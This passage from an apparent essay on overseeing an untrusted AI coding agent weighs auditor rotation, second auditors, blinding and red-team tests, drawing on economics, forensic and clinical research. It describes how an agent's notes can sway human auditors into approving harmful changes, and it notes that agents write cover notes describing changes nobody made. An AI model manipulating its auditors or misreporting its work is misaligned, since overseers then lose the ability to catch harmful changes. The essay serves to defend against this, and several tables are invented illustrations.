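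The researchers then randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a different system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the original reading. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these *back-checks* earned more.

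False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the new arrangements caused the improvement, rather than the selection of more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the measures as a package, so nobody can tell how much random assignment achieved by itself. They argue that the measures depend on each other. Back-checks are a weak deterrent, for example, if an auditor can still win customers by being lenient.

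An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of how auditors are assigned. From 2012, towns had to accept auditors drawn at random instead of choosing their own. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that this broke the connections between auditors and mayors, and that towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments improved. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors conflict of interest*, found that the towns' reported finances got worse, and took this as a sign of stricter auditing. Both interpretations could be right, but it's uncomfortable that opposite results can count as success. A company introducing random assignment should decide beforehand what results it expects, such as fewer faults turning up later in accepted changes.

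Rotation also reduced bribery in a laboratory experiment. In *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999), students played 30 rounds of a game in which a "firm" could send money to an "official". The official then chose between an honest decision and one that helped the firm at a greater cost to everyone else in the session. When the pairs stayed the same, officials made the harmful choice in 43.3% of rounds. When Abbink re-matched the players at random each round, this fell to 14.3%, and the average bribe fell by 44%.

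Each firm in the rotating version kept meeting the same three officials, but the players didn't know this and couldn't tell whom they were facing. Rotation may therefore work even with a small pool, as long as neither side can recognise the other, which is a good reason to keep auditors' names from the agent.

In later experiments, rotation mostly changed the officials' behaviour. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that firms offered bribes as often with rotation as without it, but officials accepted fewer. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries reciprocated bribes from strangers less often, and German firms also offered fewer bribes.

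The evidence from company accounts is less favourable. The European Union generally limits an audit firm to ten years with the same listed company, bank or similar client, though member states can allow up to 20 years after a public tender or 24 with joint auditors. The partners in charge must leave after seven years and stay away for three. The United States never required companies to rotate audit firms, but Chicago Booth's *2017 - 18 Year in Review* describes mandatory rotation of partners after five years.

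Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied the effects of compulsory partner rotation between 2008 and 2014 in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. Their data covered 2,385 compulsory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, they found no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. Audit hours rose after a change while fees fell, so audit firms seem to have absorbed much of the cost.

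Those partners all worked under the five-year limit, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they stayed for 15 years. But it is evidence that a few years of contact don't normally corrupt a professional who has colleagues, written standards and a reputation to protect.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Factories in Gujarat could pay their auditors and hire the same ones again. Our company's agents can do neither, so much of what went wrong there has no direct equivalent here. Abbink's game also depended on an exchange of favours, whereas an auditor who accepts a bad change gains nothing from the model, except perhaps less work.

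The project team is more like the factory. It has deadlines, wants its agents' changes accepted, and may be able to make an auditor's working life unpleasant. Auditors therefore still need an equivalent of central payment. They should report to someone outside the team, and their pay should not depend on how many changes they accept.

An untrusted model can also influence an auditor without offering anything. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a small experiment in which AI auditors judged borderline cases put forward by another AI. In 12% of cases, the auditor first objected and then approved after an explanation that contained no new evidence. When the other AI could not reply, it won no false approvals in 25 cases. Rotation can remove only the influence that comes from long contact, because a new auditor would still read the same explanation.

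When a town gets a new auditor, the mayor still remembers how the last one was handled, but a company can delete its AI agents' memories of auditors. If it keeps those memories and the agents share them, what one agent learns about an auditor is available to all of them, so rotating the auditor between agents achieves very little.

Our auditor also works at a faster pace, seeing ten changes a week, whereas an auditor in Gujarat visited a plant three times a year. Results about years of contact with a client may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly an auditor gets used to a model.

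### How much a second auditor helps

Under rotation, each change still has only one auditor. The company could instead have two people audit each change and block it if either objects. A harmful change would then get through only if the model sways both auditors. If the model sways each auditor 30% of the time and their errors are independent, it sways both in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases.

Independence is a strong assumption. If *p* is the chance of swaying one auditor and *r* is the correlation between the two auditors' errors, the chance of swaying both is

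*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%, more than twice as high.

| Correlation between errors | Both auditors swayed | Second swayed when the first was |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

Two auditors who have never met can easily make correlated errors if they read the same message. Suppose there are 13 harmful changes, each with its own note. Six of the notes contain an argument that sways 65% of the people who read it, and the other seven sway nobody. Averaged over all 13, an auditor is swayed 30% of the time. But if the first auditor has been swayed, the note must be one of the six persuasive ones, so the second auditor has a 65% chance of being swayed too. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.5.

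The best remedy is to give the second auditor the task and the code but not the agent's note or the first auditor's verdict, so that neither can influence the second audit. The two auditors may still make the same mistakes, because some code is hard for anyone to follow and auditors in one company tend to have similar training. Comments in the code can also influence both unless the company removes them.

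Auditing everything twice would be a poor use of our company's time. Its 12 auditors can check 120 changes once or 60 changes twice. Suppose the agents submit ten harmful changes in a week, and an auditor always recognises a harmful change unless the model has swayed them. Auditing a random selection once gives a 35% chance of catching at least one harmful change. Auditing each selected change twice covers only half as many changes, so the chance falls to 24% if the auditors' errors are independent and 22% if they correlate at 0.5.

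Two auditors also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly objects to 10% of sound changes and their errors are independent, at least one will object to 19% of sound changes.

A second audit makes more sense for the few changes that could do the most damage, such as changes to billing, which the company would audit anyway. The company could also repeat a random fifth of its audits, as Gujarat did. With the same 12 people, that would allow 100 first audits and 20 repeats a week. The repeats would catch some mistakes, but they would be most useful for showing how often the first auditor accepts something an independent auditor would not.

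### Keeping what auditors know

The main drawback of rotation is lost knowledge of the project. Someone who has audited the billing code for six months knows that the server keeps ID numbers for 24 hours and will notice an unannounced change to 12 hours, which a newcomer might miss. Vannutelli found that random assignment improved towns' finances more when the auditors had more expertise, and suggests there may be a trade-off between avoiding bias and having information.

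Suppose a new auditor needs four weeks to settle in, and each audit takes 20% longer during that time. A company that would otherwise complete 120 audits a week would complete 100 if everyone changed projects every four weeks, about 114 if they changed quarterly, and about 118 if they changed yearly. These figures don't account for the faults that newcomers miss, which could matter more than the lost time.

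Good records and overlapping terms can recover some of the knowledge lost when auditors rotate. EU law requires the outgoing audit firm to give its successor access to earlier reports, and requires firms to rotate senior staff gradually, as individuals rather than as a whole team. Gipper and colleagues found evidence that American firms use "shadowing" to prepare for a change of lead partner. They also found more disruption when several team members were new to a client at once.

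Our company could give its 12 auditors six-month terms and replace two each month, so that ten always have at least a month's experience. Each departing auditor would spend a few days working alongside their successor and leave a file with past faults, unanswered questions and the parts of the code that break most easily. The agent has the most information about the project, but if it wrote that file, its messages would shape a new auditor's view just when that auditor is least able to check them.

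## Blinding auditors to the source and the expected answer

A second auditor who gets the code without the agent's note or the first auditor's verdict is partly blinded. A company could blind first auditors in the same way and hide other facts too. Medical researchers, forensic scientists and academic conferences have studied blinding, with results ranging from large benefits to none.

### Four facts to withhold

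| Fact | Bias it can cause | When hiding it is impossible or harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what made the work | Leniency towards an author with a good reputation, or harshness towards one with a bad reputation | The style gives the author away, or the auditor needs to know the author's typical faults |
| What the model concludes | A search for evidence that supports the model's answer | The conclusion is itself the work product |
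| What earlier reviewers decided | Agreement without a fresh look | The auditor has to check whether somebody fixed an earlier fault |
| What hangs on the outcome | A standard that shifts with who is waiting for the result | The auditor needs to know how much damage a fault could do |

The model's conclusion is often the hardest part to hide. Submitting the billing change implies that it works, so the company can hide only the agent's reasons and assurances, such as "this should be rare". For a written data analysis, the company could give the auditor the question and the data first, and have them choose a method before reading the model's analysis.

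Only some of the stakes are relevant to the audit. The auditor has to know that the code charges customers, because a fault there does more damage than one in a colour scheme, but doesn't need to know that the sales team has promised the fix to its biggest customer by Friday.

In *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) offer laboratories a worksheet for sorting information like this. It uses ratings from 1 to 5 for how strongly a fact could bias the analyst, how open it is to interpretation and how irrelevant it is to the task. Based on published experiments, they give a colleague's decision about the same evidence a 4 for biasing power and a 5 for irrelevance. Knowing that somebody's case depends on the result gets a 5 for both. These ratings are judgements, but our company could use them to decide what auditors see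 first, later or never.

### What clinical trials show

In many clinical trials, an assessor judges whether each patient got better. Assessors who know which patients received the new treatment may see the improvement they hope for. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues collected 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed.

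The unblinded assessors found 26% fewer treatment failures than the blinded ones. The gap was 35% among patients who had the new treatment and 18% in the comparison groups, so the treatments looked better than they were. The *odds ratio* here is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it. Unblinded assessors' ratios were 36% lower on average (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). If blinded assessors put the ratio at 0.80, for example, unblinded ones would put it at about 0.51.

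This bias would be easy to miss. The two groups of assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. A company that only measured how often blinded and unblinded auditors agreed might conclude that blinding made no difference. It should instead compare how many objections each group raises. If blinded auditors would object to 24 of 120 changes, a 26% drop without blinding would leave about 18 objections.

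Other research found no clear effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials with blinded assessors to similar trials without them. Across 46 meta-analyses of subjective outcomes, the ratio between their results was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a ratio of 1.00 for harmful effects of medicines, based on 858 trials.

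Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding, although they think it may matter less than people believe. They warn that the blinded and unblinded trials they compared may have differed in other ways. Hróbjartsson and colleagues avoided most of this problem because their blinded and unblinded assessors judged largely the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of this research, treats comparisons within a trial as more reliable, and these point towards bias. I find them more convincing too, although 21 trials leave a lot of uncertainty about the size of the bias.

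### Fingerprint experts and earlier verdicts

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports an experiment on only five fingerprint experts, who had an average of 17 years' experience. They had agreed to an unannounced test some time in the next year. During normal work, a colleague handed each of them a pair of prints and mentioned that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. In fact, each pair came from a real case five years earlier, in which the same expert had declared it a match.

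The researchers told the experts to ignore the background and look only at the prints. Four of the five still changed their earlier verdict. Three now judged the prints a definite non-match, and one could not decide.

The experiment had no control group, and experts sometimes contradict themselves even without misleading context. In a study cited by Quigley-McBride and colleagues, examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least four of five experts would reverse themselves is about 1 in 2,200. The context probably mattered, then, but five people can't show how often it would matter elsewhere, and few auditors will hear anything as suggestive as that story.

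In the Madrid bombing case, FBI examiners matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, with "100%" certainty. The examiners who verified the match knew what the first one had concluded. Quigley-McBride and colleagues argue that such verifiers tend to agree with their colleague, so their agreement is not independent support.

A verdict from software can have the same effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a criminal's face with three candidate faces, each with a similarity score that supposedly came from the search software. The scores were random, but people judged the faces with high scores to be more like the criminal's. Our company should hide the rating from any automated reviewer it has until the auditor has reached a verdict.

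Context can also make experts too cautious. *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009) found that context made fingerprint specialists more reluctant to declare a match and affected novices more strongly. Similarly, an auditor who hears that someone has already objected to a change may reject sound work.

### What peer review shows about reputation

People are inclined to give the benefit of the doubt to an agent whose last 200 changes were sound, as they are to a famous scientist. In *double-blind* peer review, reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, while in *single-blind* review they do.

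*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) reports an experiment in which the organisers of a computer science conference randomly assigned reviewers to see or not see authors' names. Both groups reviewed the same papers. Reviewers who could see the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from top universities and companies. The paper also describes a journal's experiment in which 119 reviewers read the same manuscript, and those who knew who wrote it were significantly more favourable.

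An older experiment by Rebecca Blank, with 1,498 papers, is harder to interpret. *Case for the double-blind peer review* (2018) reports that hiding authors' names made reviewers more critical and lowered the acceptance rate. It made no significant difference for authors from the top or bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were.

Greater strictness is useful only if reviewers reject the right papers. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR, which switched to double-blind review in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell significantly after the switch. Papers rejected before the switch later attracted more citations than those rejected after it, which suggests that blinded reviewers were better at identifying weak papers. The study was not a randomised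 experiment, though, and citations are a rougher measure of quality than a count of the faults a company later finds.

### The billing change in four steps

Auditors eventually need some of the facts that could bias them. Forensic scientists usually handle this problem by controlling the order in which examiners see the facts. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) propose that examiners analyse the print from the crime scene, record their findings and their confidence, and only then see the suspect's print. They call this *linear sequential unmasking*. *Biased and Biasing* notes that the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this order partly because of the Mayfield error.

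For the billing change, it could work like this:

1. The auditor gets the task as the company wrote it, the edited code without its comments, and the test results. The company hides the agent's note, the name of the model, any earlier reviews and the sales team's deadline.
2. The auditor notices that the server deletes ID numbers after 24 hours and writes: "Reject. A customer who reconnects after 24 hours can pay twice. Confidence 80%." The system locks this entry.
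3. The auditor sees the agent's explanation, which gives the same limit and adds that such cases should be rare.
4. The auditor keeps the verdict or changes it. The system logs any change next to the original entry, with the reason.

"The agent expects this to be rare" would be a poor reason for switching to acceptance, because it only repeats the message. "Our connection records show no customer reconnecting after 24 hours in the past year" would be a good one, because the auditor would have used the message to find a relevant question and the company's own records to answer it.

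Dror and colleagues also want to limit examiners' revisions to their first analysis. They suggest capping the number of changes, letting examiners add findings but not delete them, or making confident findings harder to revise than tentative ones. A laboratory could require a blind review by somebody else before a confident finding is reversed, or forbid such reversals altogether. They mention an FBI study, *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014), in which an erroneous identification involved substantial revisions after the examiner had seen the comparison print.

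The rule that examiners can add but not delete suits our company especially well. An auditor who reads the note and finds a new problem should be free to reject the change. But withdrawn objections would help a harmful model, so the company should require more evidence before an auditor withdraws one. If an auditor is only 55% sure after reading the code, a second auditor could look at it before either of them reads the note.

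### Whether the first verdict holds

Recording a verdict first may not stop the model from changing the auditor's mind. In Anthropic's trial, analysts who had already stated a preference switched sides in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them. Auditors might hold out better, since the analysts hadn't written their view in a locked record or had to justify the switch, and both options were defensible. But the result is a reason not to assume that they will.

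*Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested ordering directly, and its results are also discouraging. In the study, 308 people, most with no experience of such work, assessed whether a fictional sex offender would reoffend. They filled in a standard risk scale, which put the risk below average, and then decided how closely to follow it. One group never saw irrelevant information about the case, another saw it before using the scale, and the third saw it afterwards.

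The irrelevant information biased people's assessments, and showing it later didn't reduce the bias. The data were about six times as likely if the order made no difference as if later disclosure reduced the bias. Oberlader and Verschuere also cite a meta-analysis covering 8,474 people, which found that inadmissible evidence influenced jurors even when they were told to ignore it. Telling an auditor to disregard the agent's arguments is therefore unlikely to be enough.

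Supporters of sequential unmasking objected that laboratories should withhold irrelevant information altogether, not just delay it. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere explain that this is often impractical in psychological assessments, where nobody has settled which facts are relevant. They agree that they didn't test whether logging changes helps and that researchers should repeat the work with experts. Their participants also gave no overall assessment before seeing the extra information, so they had less to defend than our auditor does.

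Dror and colleagues claim more modestly that logging makes bias easier to see but does not rule it out. A company can get more protection by acting on what it finds in the logs. Suppose auditors first read only the code and recognise eight in ten of the harmful changes they check, but then withdraw 60% of those objections after reading the agent's notes. They would reject only about three in ten of the harmful changes. If the company sent every withdrawn objection to a second auditor who read only the code and also recognised eight in ten, the two auditors together would stop about seven in ten.

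Auditors with similar training often miss the same faults, but that does little harm here, because the second auditor only has to confirm a fault the first one found. The extra work is also modest. If auditors wrongly object to 12 sound changes a week and withdraw 60% of those objections after reading the notes, the company needs about seven extra audits a week.

### Mixing human and AI work

To hide the source, a company could put the model's changes and changes written by people in the same queue, run all of them through the same formatting tool and remove the names. Auditors would then have to judge each change on its merits.

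Auditors can sometimes recognise the source of work from the work itself. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to exclude trials in which X-rays showed a ceramic material that only the treated patients had. An agent's code might be just as recognisable from the way it names things or the number of tests it adds. Many developers also use AI for the changes they submit under their own names, so "written by a person" may not be a meaningful category.

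The mix also has to be fairly even. If nine in ten changes in the queue came from agents, an auditor who always guessed "agent" would be right 90% of the time. But each audit of a human-written change leaves one fewer for the agents' work. With ten harmful changes among the agents' 2,000, and auditors who recognise eight in ten of the harmful changes they review, 120 audits of the agents' work have a 39% chance of catching at least one. That chance falls to 32% if a fifth of the audits go to human-written changes, and to 22% if half do. Such a reduction is hard to justify unless the company wants to audit its employees' changes anyway.

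The company may be better off if its auditors know the source. Reviewers who see a famous name become too generous, but auditors who know that a change came from an untrusted model may rightly look harder. They also know which faults to look for, such as a cover note that describes changes nobody made, which is typical of coding agents.

Forensic scientists have a similar debate about whether context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled the decisions mathematically. When irrelevant information leads an examiner to require less similarity for a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. This is a good argument for withholding irrelevant information from auditors, such as the sales team's deadline, but a weaker one for withholding the source, which can be relevant.

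Our company can keep most of the benefit by guiding where auditors look without influencing whom they believe. Every auditor could use the same checklist, covering the typical faults of both people and agents, and treat every change as if an untrusted model had written it. The company can reveal the source after the first verdict and let the auditor look again. It should never show the agent's acceptance rate, which gives no information about this particular code.

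I would therefore make hiding the source the lowest priority for most companies. Withholding the agent's arguments and earlier verdicts takes less effort and addresses the most important influence here.

### Signs that blinding has failed

A company that hides the source can test whether the blinding worked by asking auditors to guess the source. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a pilot trial in which assessors guessed who had received the treatment. Their guesses were significantly associated with the actual assignments, possibly because participants had accidentally revealed something.

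If half the changes in a queue come from agents, auditors who can't tell the source should get about 50 of 100 guesses right. They would get 60 or more right by luck only about 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests that something is revealing the source. If the queue is uneven, the company should compare how often auditors guess "agent" for each kind of work. If they do so for 85% of the agents' changes and 60% of the human-written ones, something is revealing the source.

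The company should also ask auditors what prompted each guess. An auditor who has just found a serious fault may guess "agent" only because of the fault, without recognising the agent's style. If several auditors mention the same clue, such as the way the tests are named, the formatting tool can remove it.

The log of verdicts can reveal other failures. Some first verdicts may have been recorded after the auditor opened the note. An auditor may start recording 50% confidence for everything, which leaves room to agree with whatever comes next. First entries may become as short as "looks fine", or the agent's phrases may appear in the reasons for changing a verdict. If auditors accept more changes just before release dates, they probably know about the deadlines.

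A company shouldn't take its own procedure as proof that auditors are blind. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials, of which 18 relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported that the assessors were blinded, but five didn't explain how. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* adds that no analysis can reliably correct the bias once it has entered the results. If our company discovers that auditors had been able to see the agents' notes, it should have other people repeat the most important audits without the notes.

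## Testing whether auditors can be swayed

A company that filters notes, rotates auditors and hides earlier verdicts still has to guess how well these measures work, because most of the evidence comes from other people doing other tasks. It can learn more by *red-teaming* its own auditors, which means having somebody play the adversary to see whether the defences hold. In this case, the adversary sends auditors a message that argues for accepting a faulty change. The aim is to find out how many auditors accept the change because of the message.

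### Building the test

The company needs changes for which it already knows the right verdict. It can reuse past faults or have engineers put new ones into sound changes. It also needs sound changes, since an auditor who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Two engineers who won't take part in the test should agree on each verdict beforehand.

These *planted cases* go into the ordinary queue. Somebody outside the audit team keeps a list of them and makes sure no planted fault enters the product, whatever the auditor decides.

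A random draw then determines whether a planted case comes with no message, a neutral description or a one-sided argument for accepting the code. If there is a message, a second draw determines whether the restriction under test applies to it. The code stays the same throughout, so once enough auditors have judged it under each condition, any difference too large to be chance must come from the message or the restriction. The coin flips in Anthropic's trial served the same purpose. No auditor should see the same change twice.

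Suppose the company tests its filter and gets these invented results:

| Message | Filter | Faulty changes accepted | Sound changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 90% |
| Neutral | Off | 20% | 94% |
| Neutral | On | 20% | 92% |
| One-sided | Off | 60% | 96% |
| One-sided | On | 35% | 93% |

The one-sided message raised acceptance of faulty changes by 40 points, and the filter reduced that increase by 25 points. Without the neutral messages, the company couldn't tell whether auditors had responded to one-sided advocacy or just to receiving any message. That matters because even neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often in Marusich and colleagues' experiment.

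The one-sided messages should come from a model instructed to argue for acceptance, rather than from the untrusted model's everyday notes, most of which are probably honest. The company should also write down its main comparison and the number of cases before it starts, because with five conditions and two kinds of change, someone who looks for a favorable comparison afterwards will usually find one.

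### Why counting attempts isn't enough

How often a model tries to manipulate people may not show how much it would sway auditors, so having software count the attempts may not replace a test with real auditors, even though it would be much cheaper. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured both the attempts and their effects, and found that the frequency of attempts did not track the size of the effects.

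Nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, received one-sided information, then rated their view again. About a third read information cards. Another third had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal but was told not to deceive anyone. The rest talked to the same model, which was explicitly told to use manipulative cues.

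A second AI model searched the public policy conversations for eight kinds of cue, such as appeals to fear. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of responses from the model without them. The effects on people differed much less. The next table shows how many participants switched to the side that the cards or the model favoured, counting only those who began on the opposite side.

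| Subject | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the model with manipulative instructions used cues in more than three times as many responses, but the gap between 46% and 49% could easily be chance. Appeals to fear or guilt were even associated with less belief change. A filter that deleted all eight kinds of cue might therefore look very effective when measured by the number of cues removed, but hardly change an auditor's decisions.

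Attempts to sway auditors are still worth counting. Akbulut and colleagues treat an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a harm whether or not it succeeds. A developer that finds such attempts in its agents' notes learns something about the agents, though not how its auditors will respond.

Simulated auditors are a poor substitute for real ones. In conversations with simulated participants, the cue rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, more than double the rates with real people. Gausen argues that automated tests can spot persuasive arguments, but an argument's effect depends on who reads it and what they already believed. The UK AI Security Institute's persuasion researchers therefore regard randomised trials with people as the gold standard.

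In the health results, the model with only a covert goal did no better than the cards, perhaps because the cards were written as focus-group reviews and were unusually convincing. A company that compared its agents' notes only with another persuasive document could wrongly conclude that the notes had no influence. Comparing the notes with the no-message condition as well guards against this mistake.

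Results on one subject didn't predict results on the others well, and results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. A company should therefore test auditors on the kind of code they audit, and shouldn't assume results from one office hold in another.

The test should also count auditors' verdicts instead of asking how convincing a note was. In the policy studies, people could give part of their bonus to a campaign group. About 15% of those who had talked to either version of the model gave money to a group on its side, compared with 12% of those given the cards. The difference was not significant, although the model had clearly changed more minds.

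### How many decisions the test needs

Researchers often plan for *80% power* at a *5% significance level*. This means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the acceptance rates in the two conditions, the approximate number of decisions in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

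Suppose a restriction cuts acceptance of faulty changes from 65% to 30%, about as much as the warden reduced a misleading AI's success. Then

*n* = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.21) / 0.35² = 28.

A fall from 10% to 5% also halves the failures, but detecting it takes far more decisions:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.05² ≈ 430.

If each of the 12 auditors gets one planted fault a week, the company needs five weeks to collect the 56 decisions required to detect the larger effect. Collecting the 860 required for the smaller effect would take well over a year, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

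More planted cases would speed up the test, but each one replaces a real audit. Even 12 a week would leave 108 real audits instead of 120. In the earlier example with ten harmful changes a week, that would lower the chance of catching at least one from 39% to 36%.

A perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose auditors see 60 faulty changes with one-sided messages and reject them all. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of such a run would be

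0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

60 successes are only just enough to make a failure rate of 5% implausible, and a rate of 3% or 4% would be consistent with them. After *n* trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*. To show that it was below 1%, the company would need about 300 trials without a failure.

### Why ten decisions by one auditor count for less

These calculations all assume that the decisions are independent, as they would be if a different person made each one. But an auditor who gives the model the benefit of the doubt once will probably do so again, so a second decision from the same auditor adds less information than one from a different auditor would.

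If *m* is the number of decisions per auditor and *r* is the correlation between them, *m* decisions are worth

*m* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten decisions by one auditor are worth 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6. However many cases that auditor judges, the total never exceeds 1/0.2 = 5.

This puts a hard limit on how much evidence a small team can collect. If six auditors work with the filter and six without it, each group can provide the equivalent of at most 30 independent decisions, however long the test runs. That would barely be enough to detect a fall from 65% to 30%, and far too few to detect a fall from 10% to 5%.

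The company could recruit more people, such as developers from other teams, though they may not react as experienced auditors do. It could also have every auditor judge some cases with the filter and some without. Comparing each auditor's judgments with and without the filter largely cancels out how lenient or strict that auditor is in general. Most companies with a dozen auditors will have to use this second approach, but what auditors read in one case can affect how they judge the next.

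### Auditors who get used to the notes

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people made decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour might change as they got used to the algorithm.

Auditors may come to rely on notes through repeated exposure, but a test that shows them notes on a random half of their cases gives them only half that exposure. In Wang and Baiocchi's mathematical model of growing over-reliance, such a test misses about half of the effect of habit, no matter how long it runs.

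They recommend a schedule in which some people always have the algorithm's help, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. A three-month version for auditors could produce invented results like these:

| Months in which auditors see notes | Faulty changes accepted in month 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Month 3 only | 30% |
| All three | 45% |
| Months 1 and 2 | 28% |

Notes raise acceptance by 10 points among auditors seeing them for the first time, and by another 15 among those who have had them for two months. The most worrying result is in the last row, where auditors who no longer see any notes still accept faulty changes 8 points more often than colleagues who never had them. Either they have lost some skill or they have kept a more lenient standard. Two further groups, with notes in month 1 only or in months 2 and 3, would allow the same comparisons a month earlier.

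Twelve auditors are far too few for the staggered schedule, since each of the six patterns would have only two people. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that small trials consider a simple split between people who always have help and people who never do. In their simulations of growing over-reliance, the staggered schedule needed at least about 175 participants to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each decision. When habits were weak, it needed over 3,600. The schedule is more realistic for a large AI developer, or for several companies working together.

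Our company can still compare how its auditors judge planted cases with and without notes. Because they already read notes in their ordinary work, the cases without notes show how they judge when a familiar aid is missing. The comparison therefore shows how notes affect people who are used to them, which is what the company most needs to know. It doesn't show how those people would judge if they had never seen a note. Repeating the comparison after six months would at least show whether the notes' influence is growing.

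Wang and Baiocchi also warn that colleagues can affect each other's opinion of an algorithm. If auditors discuss planted cases, those in one condition can be influenced by what those in another saw. A company with several sites can assign whole sites to different conditions, but one with a single team can only ask its auditors not to discuss the cases until the test is over.

### Auditors whose standards move

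Comparing auditors before and after a company introduces a filter is less reliable than randomising, because the auditors' standards may have changed in the meantime.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated research ideas and one written by people. After a median of 24 days, they rated six newly selected AI-generated ideas and the same human-written one, which they hadn't been told to expect again. Among the 57 scientists analyzed, the human-written idea's average score rose by 0.61 points out of 10 (p = 0.005).

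The updated analysis kept all 63 participants and found a rise of 0.44 points. Across eight ways of handling outliers, the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points and was statistically significant in some but not others, so it isn't clear that scientists in general became more generous. It is much clearer that individuals were inconsistent. The researchers estimated from the 57-person data that one person's score had to change by more than 3 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had really changed.

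Even an uncertain drift in ratings can ruin a before-and-after comparison. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues tuned their system to the scientists' ratings, and the new AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second. But the unchanged idea had gained more, and no improvement remained after the researchers corrected for this.

The same could happen with the filter. Suppose auditors accept 50% of faulty changes with one-sided notes in January and 40% in June, after the company introduces the filter. If the share of faulty changes they accept without notes also falls, from 30% to 20%, they have become stricter in general, and the filter may have done nothing. The company can only discover this if it repeats some control cases without notes in June.

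An auditor would probably recognise a change they spent 40 minutes on, so the company should give the repeated cases to different people or put the same fault into different code. Randomising within each month largely removes the problem of drift, because any drift then affects all conditions alike. The control cases are still useful for comparing one year's test with the next.

### Faults that hardly ever appear

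Auditors can miss faults simply because faults are rare, even when the model does nothing to influence them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people searched for a target in a series of images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%.

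Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite similar increases in miss rates elsewhere, from 10% to between 30% and 40%. The usual explanation is that people become less willing to report a target rather than less able to see it. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention.

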